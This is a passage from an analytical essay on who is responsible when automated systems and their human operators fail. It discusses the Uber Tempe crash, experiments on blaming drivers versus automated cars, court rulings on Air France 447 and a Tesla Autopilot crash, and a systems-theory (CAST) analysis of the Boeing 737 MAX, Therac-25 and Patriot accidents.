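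This leaves the driver very little time to react. At the rate of braking that police measured on that road, a car travelling at 44 miles per hour needs about 70 feet to stop:

143 − 42.6 − 70 ≈ 30 feet

The car covered 30 feet in about half a second. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, a critique on his own website, notes that the police report puts the expected reaction time at 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. A driver who took 1.25 seconds to react would have needed about 151 feet to stop and would have reached Herzberg at low speed.

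Green also objects to how the police arrived at 143 feet. They put a stand-in for Herzberg on the road and found that a driver could see her from 637 feet away. They then shortened this distance because real drivers would not be expecting her. But in the actual crash, when the car was 637 feet away, Herzberg was further to the left and probably not yet on the road. Green suggests starting from 350 feet, a figure in the NTSB's report. Shortening that by the same proportion leaves 79 feet, and he concludes that many normal drivers, and possibly most, could not have avoided the crash.

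He is right that the police put the stand-in in the wrong place, but there is little reason to shorten the 350 feet as if it came from a visibility test. That was the distance between Herzberg and the car when the sensors first detected her. Investigators worked out that nothing would have blocked the operator's view at that moment, but they did not find that 350 feet was the furthest at which a driver could see her.

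The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first, because drivers don't usually look outside their lane on a bend. But the car left the bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was 243 feet away, and from then on she would have been where drivers normally look. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

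The operator might not have needed to stop the car to avoid hitting Herzberg. Macrae (2022) reports in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* that, by a police calculation, she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car. This would have taken her about a third of a second at the walking speed that Green uses. An operator who braked too late to stop could still have given her that much time.

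So an operator who was watching the road would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Green has a better objection to what the police inferred from this. The police took their corrections from studies of people driving ordinary cars, but someone supervising an automated car would normally expect it to warn her of trouble. He also says "avoidable" can mean either that avoiding the crash was humanly possible or that a driver who behaved properly would probably have avoided it. Even if a crash was avoidable in both senses, a company still wouldn't know how often its operators will behave properly after months of watching a car drive itself.

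### Calculating the operator's share

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, try to measure how much an operator contributes to what a joint human–machine system does. Their measure, called ResQu, compares the uncertainty about the operator's action before and after we know the machine's output:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the operator's action and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the entropy of X, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is one bit if two actions are equally likely, and zero if we already know what the operator will do. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's output. The operator's share is zero if that output determines what the operator does, and one if the operator acts independently of the machine.

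Suppose that a program recommends treatment for half of a doctor's patients, and that she follows its advice nine times out of ten, whether it is for treatment or against. Before we know the advice, she is equally likely to treat a patient or not, so H(X) is one bit. Once we know it, the chances are 90% and 10%:

H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is 0.47/1, or about 47%. If she followed the advice 99 times out of 100, it would fall to about 8%. If she ignored the program and tossed a coin, it would be 100%. ResQu measures how independent the operator's decisions are of the machine, so a high share doesn't mean she decided well.

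Douer and colleagues therefore calculate the share for an operator who makes the best possible decisions. They studied the control room of an Israeli cheese factory, where sensors show when milk containers are empty and the operator presses a button to flush them with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly shows that a full container is empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

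Since the sensors send nearly five correct alerts a day for each container, an alert has only about a 0.025% chance of being false. The operators estimated that they could tell whether a container was empty nine times out of ten without the sensor, by remembering when they had last filled it. Even if an operator suspects that an alert is false, the chance that he is right is only about 0.2%. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels and checking an empty one costs 750, because it delays production by 15 minutes. The expected costs are then:

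- Flush: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels
- Check: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

The operator's best policy is to obey every alert, including the false ones. The sensor then completely determines what he does, so his share of the responsibility is zero.

This result depends on which actions the analysis includes. The researchers described a case to five employees in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, because he could have called the colleague who had filled the container half an hour earlier. The calculation doesn't include that option. A call that would settle the matter would be worth up to about 11 shekels if the operator suspected the alert, but less than one if he didn't. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly, but the other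 four blamed him heavily. Five answers from one factory are too few to show how people generally assign blame.

Unlike the man at the dairy, the Tempe operator didn't have to rely on the car to warn her, because she could see the road through the windscreen. An ideal operator would have braked on seeing Herzberg, whatever the software was doing, so the Tempe operator's share of responsibility under ResQu would be above zero.

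### When people catch the machine's mistakes

The same operator had responded properly earlier in the trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after an alert that the software was disengaging. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks while the software was driving. Uber's cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB's report doesn't show how often an operator had to step in, so we can't calculate how many of the software's mistakes they caught. But the crash alone doesn't show that operators were useless.

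*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers usually treat the variability of human behaviour as a liability, although procedures, training and automation would seldom work without it. The dairy partly supports this. Its operators sometimes doubted an alert because they remembered filling the container. If they did flush a full one, workers on the production line usually noticed green milk within about five minutes. The calculation shows that stopping to check was rarely worthwhile, but people still had to catch the mistakes that the sensor could not.

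People seem to do better when they get a prompt to act and enough time to respond. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Even if it had sounded the alert at once, the operator would have been too late if she had again taken three seconds to respond. Relying on her as a backup could work only if she saw the danger before the software detected it. Bainbridge would have required an automatic response to such a fast failure, and the manufacturer had built one into the car.

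People also need evidence of their own, which the Tempe operator had and the dairy operator mostly lacked, and a reason to keep looking at it. Bainbridge observes that people who control a process by hand notice abnormal readings on the instruments they use, but may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes on the others. This suggests giving supervisors real work that involves whatever they are supposed to watch. She warns against using artificial failures to keep them busy, because operators would stop trusting the machine.

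When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency brake switched on and removed the one-second delay. It had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. It limited its cars to 25 miles per hour and installed cameras that triggered a chime and an alert to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The cameras would probably have caught the operator in Tempe looking away. They would help less with someone who watches the road while thinking about something else, like the operators who wrote down numbers without noticing what they were.

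## Do courts and the public blame the nearest human?

If Elish is right about moral crumple zones, people will blame the operator more than the machine or its maker, even when the operator had little control over the accident. Psychologists have tested this with hypothetical crashes, and a few real accidents have reached the courts.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

After the 2016 Florida crash, a rumour spread that the Tesla's driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments to test whether the focus on the driver was specific to that crash, and reported them in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) reported two more in the published version, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*.

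Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. One driver was meant to drive, and a second to watch and step in if the first made a mistake. Each could be a person or a machine. In some stories only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the car would otherwise have missed. In others both did, because the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second didn't swerve away. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

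The first experiment had 786 participants, all US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table gives the average of the blame and causation ratings.

| Who was driving | What went wrong | Rating of the person | Rating of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The machine swerved into the pedestrian | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | The person swerved into the pedestrian | 87 | 16 |
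| Machine | Neither avoided the pedestrian | 73 | 57 |
| Person | Neither avoided the pedestrian | 78 | 53 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants rated the person's blame about 17 points higher than the machine's.

The person in these stories doesn't seem to have taken on the machine's share of the blame. When two people shared the car and both made a mistake, each got a rating of about 74, much the same as a person who shared it with a machine. The machine's rating was about 68 when two machines shared the car, but only 57 or 53 when one of the drivers was a person. So participants were more lenient towards a machine that shared the car with a person, but no harsher towards the person. This fits Elish's claim that the operator protects the technology's reputation, but it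 fits less well with the image of an operator who absorbs the impact.

The size of the gap varied a lot between the five experiments.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Extra points for the person when both made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Similar stories, with new participants | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. The car could hit one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Stories that looked like news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
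| 5. The same news articles, with a representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The result of the third experiment depends on which participants are included. In the preprint, Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference between ratings of the person and the machine. The published analysis left out the participants who had rated the car's programmer, and the difference became statistically significant.

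The fourth and fifth experiments used the same stories, so the gap probably shrank because different people took part. A difference of 2.6 points in a sample of 2,000 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is very small. Awad and colleagues report that 33 of 40 demographic groups in the sample blamed the person more. But these are not 33 independent results, because the groups overlap: one participant may be a woman, a parent and a Democrat.

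Awad and colleagues predict that juries will tend to excuse the carmaker when car and driver both make a mistake. They suggest that federal law may have to set safety standards for these cars, because verdicts would put too little pressure on manufacturers. But jurors come from the general public, and the sample most like it showed the smallest gap in blame between driver and car.

A small gap in blame could still matter if most people lean the same way. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) argues that journalists and friends can amplify a slight majority view until nearly everyone shares it. The same might happen in a jury room, but the participants in all these experiments gave their ratings alone, so we can't tell what they would have decided together.

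### Blame without much control

The person in these stories could have swerved, so the experiments can't show whether people blame operators who had little control. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested this with 250 participants in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. In their stories, a car drives itself successfully for a long time, then meets an unfamiliar situation and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver doesn't, and the car crashes. Each participant read one of five versions, in which the driver had been paying full attention, looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday.

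Participants recognised that the distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but still rated them about 10 points more responsible than the attentive driver. They didn't shift any responsibility to the car or its manufacturer. On average, they rated the driver about 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer and 65 points more responsible than the car.

Beckers and colleagues think it may be unreasonable to blame drivers this much. When the driver had chosen to read the news, participants could reply that his own choice left him unable to respond, and that we don't excuse drunk drivers for being slow to brake. This reply is weaker when the driver's mind wandered, as minds tend to when people supervise a machine that rarely needs intervention. Yet participants held him about as responsible as the driver who chose to read. This is the best experimental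 evidence that people blame operators for failures that the job itself makes likely.

However, Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal and role responsibility. A participant who gave the daydreaming driver 90 points might have meant only that watching the road was his job.

Operators may also hold one another responsible. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. Nobody on board would have to touch the wheel or pedals. For an ordinary journey, 21 chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For an emergency journey, 19 chose the crew. The 18 who chose the crew both times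 assigned the crew about 85% of the responsibility.

The survey respondents would be the crew themselves, not outsiders looking for someone else to blame. But the survey covered only one station and didn't describe a particular crash or specify whether the crew could have intervened, so some respondents may have assumed the crew could. One respondent said they wouldn't use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was driving.

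### When people blame the machine more

In two experiments with 198 and 317 participants, Franklin and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. Participants read about a person or a machine that made a mistake while driving alone. Overall, they blamed the machine slightly more than the person for the same mistake, but in the second experiment the difference was inconclusive for simple driving situations.

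Participants thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake, so higher expectations of machines' driving don't seem to explain why people blame them more. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard whatever they expect of them, but they had no data to confirm this.

Other studies found that people do consider how much control the human had. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite a 2023 study by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because they thought the humans had less control. They also cite a 2016 study by Li and colleagues, whose participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an automated car caused a crash than when a human driver did. Beckers and colleagues mention several studies in which people shifted responsibility to the car or its maker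 if the driver could not override the car.

People may still assign some blame to a passenger who can do nothing. In the second experiment by Awad and colleagues, when a fully automated car failed to avoid a pedestrian, participants gave the passenger a rating of 33 and the car or its manufacturer 76. But when the driver of an ordinary car made the same mistake, participants gave the car or its manufacturer 36, so they may have been reluctant to give anybody a zero.

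Most of these results are compatible. People seem willing to blame a machine that is driving alone, sometimes more than they would blame a person, but they blame it less when a person was supposed to be watching. If so, a manufacturer could reduce the blame it receives by assigning someone to supervise the machine, even if that person can do little to make it safer.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice formed on its Pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. It was at high altitude over the Atlantic, in a stormy region near the equator. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, according to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447*. The pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves, at night and without reliable speed readings. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift,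 and fell into the ocean. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died.

Search teams recovered the flight recorders two years later. In 2012, the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found that the crew had put the aircraft into a stall after mishandling the problem with the sensors, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. The prosecution focused instead on failings by Airbus and Air France, including poor training and failure to follow up earlier incidents.

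Investigating judges dismissed the case against the companies in 2019. It still went to trial in 2022, where the prosecutors themselves asked for the charges to be dropped. In April 2023, the court acquitted both companies of manslaughter. It found that they had been careless and held them liable under civil law, but it saw no proof of a "certain" causal link between their carelessness and the crash (Boursorama, *Crash du Rio-Paris*, 2026). The prosecutors appealed, and at the second trial, in the autumn of 2025, they asked for convictions despite the pilots' errors (Zougmore, *Crash du Rio-Paris*, 2026).

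On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible for the crash". The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Both courts agreed that the companies had made mistakes, but they disagreed about whether those mistakes had caused the deaths, given what the pilots did in between.

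The appeal court saw the pilots' actions as part of a process that had started long before the flight. It found that Airbus had underestimated how serious failures of the speed probes were and had not told airlines enough about them. According to TourMaG, the court also found that crews had too little preparation for stalls at high altitude, and that information about earlier incidents had not reached the right people. On this reasoning, the companies' mistakes had caused the pilots' confusion, so the confusion didn't break the link between those mistakes and the crash.

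One of the faults concerned a cockpit display. *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris' list of the faults it found, describes a message that Airbus could have added after the first incidents involving three probes to tell the crew within seconds where the problem came from. The court thought the message would have enabled the crew to respond correctly, and concluded that the lack of information had helped create the situation that allowed the deaths, in an "indirect but certain" way.

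Two courts could disagree about this because they could require certainty about different things. Suppose, for illustration, that the message would have given the pilots a 70% chance of saving the aircraft. Nobody could then be certain that the passengers would have lived if Airbus had added the message, so the omission wouldn't clearly pass the "but for" test. But it would be certain that the omission left the pilots in a more dangerous situation, and that is the certainty the appeal court's wording refers to. A court that required certainty about the deaths could accept every fact in the judgment and still acquit.

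"Solely and entirely responsible" is harder to defend as an account of what caused the crash than as a claim about who should answer for it. The court included the pilots' actions in the causal chain, so it must have accepted that they made a difference. Even as a claim about who should answer, the phrase comes close to treating the companies, instead of the pilots, as the only component that failed, which goes further than the joint-system view requires.

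The companies had blamed the pilots throughout. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the prosecutors' earlier position. Its lawyer said the decision had nothing to do with justice, law or safety. Boursorama's *Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris* reports that Air France regretted the ruling and noted that the courts had twice cleared it of criminal responsibility. Both companies have appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, which will consider points of law more than what happened in the cockpit.

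The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. That is less than €1,000 for each person who died, and a few minutes of either company's revenue. The families wanted a conviction mainly as formal recognition of what they had been through. The French pilots' union, SNPL, had joined the case as a civil party to argue that the pilots weren't the only ones to blame, and it welcomed the judgment.

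A few months later, another Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair the same maximum for involuntary manslaughter, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Swiftair's aircraft, chartered by Air Algérie, had crashed in the Sahel in July 2014.

### The Tempe operator

The criminal case after the Tempe crash had the opposite result. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019. Awad and colleagues wrote in their 2020 article that the operator's fate was still unknown. Prosecutors later charged her, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

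The Uber case comes closest of those here to Elish's prediction. The NTSB also criticised Uber, but only the person in the driver's seat was convicted. She wasn't purely a moral crumple zone, though, because watching the road would probably have made a difference. One could think she deserved her conviction and that Uber deserved one too.

Her guilty plea also leaves the prediction about juries untested, because no jury had to decide whether her behaviour excused Uber or resulted from a job that Uber had designed badly.

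### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury had to divide the fault after a crash in the Florida Keys on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

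In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a report by the US site Electrek, gives the damages as about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury imposed the punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, only on Tesla.

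The verdict gives the experiments some support, because the jury blamed the driver twice as much as the manufacturer. But the jury still held Tesla partly responsible, whereas Awad and colleagues feared that juries would excuse the manufacturer. An award of $243 million puts considerable pressure on a carmaker to change its design. The verdict therefore supports the idea of a moral crumple zone if we look at the percentages of fault, but counts against it if we look at the money.

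Tesla has appealed. In November 2026 it was still asking the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, Tesla helped cause the recklessness it cites in its defence. This reasoning resembles the French court's about the pilots.

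Outside groups have joined the argument. An association of manufacturers told the court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, according to Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce the total by about $71 million:

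3 × $43 million + $43 million = $172 million

### What the cases can show

| Accident | Outcome for the operator | Outcome for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447, 2009 | The pilots died in the crash | Acquitted in 2023, convicted in 2026; both companies have appealed |
| Tempe, 2018 | Pleaded guilty to endangerment | A county prosecutor cleared Uber |
| Florida Keys, 2019 | The jury's division left the driver with 67% of the fault | 33% of the fault and $243 million in damages; Tesla has appealed |

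These cases show that courts don't always blame the nearest human. A company can be convicted after a crash in which the operators made serious mistakes, and a prosecutor can clear a company whose safety culture official investigators later condemn. The cases can't show how often either happens, because they weren't chosen as a fair sample of accidents.

Practical reasons also affect who ends up in court. The pilots of Flight 447 were dead, so prosecutors couldn't try them. Families who sue have good reason to pursue a carmaker, which can pay much more than a driver. The two American drivers both took their eyes off the road because of a phone, yet one case led to the operator's conviction and the other to a very large award against the company. This may be partly because the first was a criminal prosecution and the second a civil suit.

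The answer can also change when a verdict is reversed. In 2023, the acquittal of Airbus and Air France could be cited as evidence that companies escape criminal punishment when their operators make mistakes. The acquittal was reversed three years later, which made the same crash evidence against this, and the Court of Cassation could reverse the outcome again.

A better test would start with a list of accidents in which a person and a machine both made mistakes, including those that never reached a court. Researchers could then record what happened to each operator and each company. They would have to count lost jobs, lost licences and private settlements as well as prosecutions and court losses, because court records can miss the first three.

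## Does studying the whole system explain and prevent more accidents?

A court can decide who pays for a crash without finding out how to prevent the next one. Supporters of the joint-system view claim that their methods are better for finding out how to prevent accidents than a search for the part that failed. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people within five months, are a good test of that claim because each approach explains them differently.

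### A faulty sensor and two crews

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, shortly after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, wrongly indicated that the nose was much too high. Boeing had added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve the aircraft's handling. MCAS responded to the false reading by repeatedly tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down, and the pilots eventually lost control.

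An investigator looking for the failed part would find the sensor first. On the Lion Air plane, it was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. She would find no such fault in the software, because MCAS met its requirements, as *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* points out. She would then turn to the pilots, who had a checklist for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The Lion Air crew didn't carry it out, and the Ethiopian crew disconnected the stabiliser's motor but then reconnected it. Her report would describe a bad sensor and two crews that mishandled a checklist. After the first crash, Boeing also implied that human error was the cause.

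A more careful investigator in the same tradition could use a correct fault tree to show that one bad sensor was enough to set off MCAS. She might also blame the requirements instead of the software, as *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* does. That paper recommends writing requirements in formal languages so that engineers can check them for gaps and contradictions. Such a check might have exposed the lack of protection against a bad sensor, but it couldn't have shown whether pilots would react as Boeing expected, because that depends on facts about pilots.

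### The steps of CAST

Leveson's procedure for investigating accidents is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. It puts into practice her theory, STAMP, that accidents come from inadequate control. She explains the steps in Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, which deals with a 2014 explosion at a Dutch chemical plant. The investigator begins by drawing the control structure as it was at the time of the accident. Then she works through four steps:

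1. She examines the physical process, identifies what failed or interacted unsafely, and asks why the physical safeguards did not work.
2. She moves up the control structure one level at a time. For each person, program or organisation, she records its responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, and why. The reasons include mistaken beliefs about the situation and pressures at work.
3. She looks for influences on several levels at once, such as safety culture, poor communication and gradual change.
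4. She recommends changes, which often supply missing feedback.

Leveson asks investigators to assume that people's actions made sense to them at the time, and to find out why. She objects to saying in a report that a person or a program "failed", because doing so criticises without explaining anything.

### The 737 MAX, level by level

*Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) applies CAST to both crashes and focuses on how engineers assess the safety of a new aircraft. Official investigations provide most of the facts about the other levels.

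At the physical level, the aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. As safeguards, the pilots could move the stabiliser back with switches on their control columns, disconnect its motor, or turn it by hand with a wheel. The Ethiopian pilots disconnected the motor, but at that speed the force of the air on the tail was too great for them to turn the wheel. They reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They were probably trying to regain control after the checklist had stopped helping, although reconnecting the motor looks like a mishandling of the checklist.

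| Level | Information or assumption | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | One sensor's reading that the nose was too high | A comparison with the other sensor, and a limit on repeated activation |
| Pilots | Lion Air's crew had no description of MCAS; the Ethiopian crew had instructions that Boeing issued after the first crash | A clear sign of what was moving the stabiliser |
| Lion Air's mechanics | A report of wrong speed and altitude readings on the previous flight | The news that the previous crew had disconnected the stabiliser's motor to keep control |
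| Boeing | Pilots would recognise the problem and deal with it quickly | A realistic test of that assumption, with all the alarms that a bad sensor sets off |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator | Some of its engineers did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful | An up-to-date description of MCAS |

The missing safety constraint was roughly that one false reading must never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can correct.

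Boeing's engineers had considered a false activation and assumed that the pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the checklist. Engineers use such assumptions to judge how severe a failure would be, and the severity determines how much protection the design needs. Under US regulatory guidance, a failure that mainly makes the crew's job harder may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but one that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion. Assuming that pilots will cope can therefore raise the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10,000.

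Rose identifies a second unwritten assumption, that a false MCAS activation would look like a runaway stabiliser. The runaway stabiliser checklist was for movement that "occurs continuously", but MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and then stopped. If the pilots moved it back, MCAS could not start again for five seconds. A crew that saw the stabiliser start and stop could reasonably conclude that the checklist was for a different problem.

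A fault tree that Rose reproduces has a similar gap. In this tree, the stabiliser becomes dangerous only if it runs away undetected and the column cutout also fails. The cutout normally stops automatic movement when a pilot pulls back on the control column. The tree includes a probability of less than one in a billion. But MCAS was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing designed it to bypass the cutout. The bad sensor appears in a separate tree about misleading airspeed and altitude readings.

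Safety standards also allow engineers to multiply the probability of a failure by the probability of an unusual flight condition, if the two are independent. Suppose that MCAS activates falsely once in 100,000 flights and that an aircraft leaves its normal range of speeds and angles once in 1,000. If the two are independent, both happen on one flight in 100 million. But a false activation can itself push the aircraft out of its normal range. If it does so half the time, both happen on one flight in 200,000, or 500 times as often.

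CAST's third step covers pressure and change over time. Kroll and colleagues report that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities concerning MCAS. According to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024), government investigators later showed that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had known about the problem well before the crashes. After the first crash, a Boeing vice president promised a redesign in "maybe six weeks-ish". That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but it let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing still hadn't finished the redesign when a second aircraft crashed, more than four months after the first.

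How to prevent similar accidents depends partly on whether anyone at Boeing hid the danger. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) found no concealment or poor coordination in the safety assessment of MCAS. It blamed faulty reasoning, which Boeing had stated openly but which treated each issue separately. In 2021, however, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Better methods of analysis could correct faulty reasoning, but a regulator also needs a way to detect deception. CAST can treat deception as a breakdown in communication, though that understates it.

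### What CAST added

CAST explains much more than a report limited to a bad sensor and two crews would. It gives reasons why trained pilots might not recognise the problem, why Boeing thought one sensor was enough and why the FAA approved the design. But official investigators had reached many of the same conclusions without CAST. The Lion Air report, in a passage Rose quotes, links the reliance on one sensor to incorrect assumptions about how the crew would respond.

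Rose objects that most analyses identify these assumptions but don't examine why standard safety assessments failed to catch them. He finds that the standards give too little weight to human behaviour and offer little help in finding unnoticed assumptions. They also deal badly with accidents in which nothing fails, and with causes that reinforce or cancel one another. One standard assumes that crews follow documented procedures in foreseeable conditions.

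This addition is useful because engineers use the same standards for other airliners. It is harder to show that the standards' weaknesses caused the crashes. Perrow's complaint applies again, since many aircraft passed similar assessments and didn't crash.

### Three earlier accidents

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The first explanation for the accident was that they had then wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. The President's Commission found that the same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had also interfered with the cooling water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in an internal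 memo that this could damage a reactor at full power. When the accident happened more than a year later, nobody had passed clear instructions to the operators at Three Mile Island.

This explanation is more useful for preventing accidents, because a warning that reached the control room could have changed what the operators did. It also counts against Perrow's emphasis on interactions that nobody can foresee. Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations knew of the dangers behind such disasters but did not act on them, and they reject the idea that these disasters are freak accidents.

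The Therac-25, a radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six overdoses between 1985 and 1987. After the second, the manufacturer couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch that reported the position of the machine's turntable. It changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed, and a hospital physicist traced two of them to a software error that appeared when a technician typed quickly. The manufacturer told hospitals to disable a key on the keyboard, but the last overdose came from a different software error.

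In 1993, Leveson and Clark Turner published an investigation into why a single software error could hurt anybody. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same error, but separate hardware stopped it from giving an overdose. The manufacturer had removed this protection from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Kroll and colleagues also cite overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment, which led people to discount reports of accidents. Of the three cases, this one best supports the claim that studying the whole system prevents more accidents, because the manufacturer kept repairing the part it suspected and patients kept getting hurt. The remedy could still be a component, in this case a hardware lock, but the investigator had to look at the whole machine to see that it was needed.

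In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. An investigator looking for a failed part would find the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly, which had probably stopped working. A British board of inquiry found several other problems. The Patriot's software wrongly classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, partly because its criteria covered such missiles worldwide instead of the few Iraq might have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and its training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew lacked a wider view of the air traffic.

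Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Repairing the Tornado's equipment would not have prevented this second accident. The US Defense Science Board later reported that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software.

### Autonomous weapons and automated cars

The Patriot had people supervising it, but militaries may use weapons that choose targets themselves. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applies Perrow's theory to these weapons. Because weapons are supposed to hurt people, the paper defines an accident as harm to people nobody meant to harm, or harm at a time or place nobody intended.

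UNIDIR expects many autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled. Interactions inside them could create feedback that operators can't see or can't stop in time. It lists several possible causes, including false signals from an enemy, conditions that change after launch, and a "flash war" in which weapons interact in ways that nobody planned. It concludes that teaming people with machines won't be enough to prevent such accidents, because automation can give people more to think about and make them less aware of what is happening. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, which gives this some support.

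However, UNIDIR was making a prediction, and few weapons in 2016 were autonomous in any general way. Its evidence comes from other industries, including Chernobyl, the two lost space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Perrow doesn't count Chernobyl or the first shuttle loss as normal accidents. These examples show that organisations with many safeguards can have disasters, but they don't show that complexity and tight coupling caused them.

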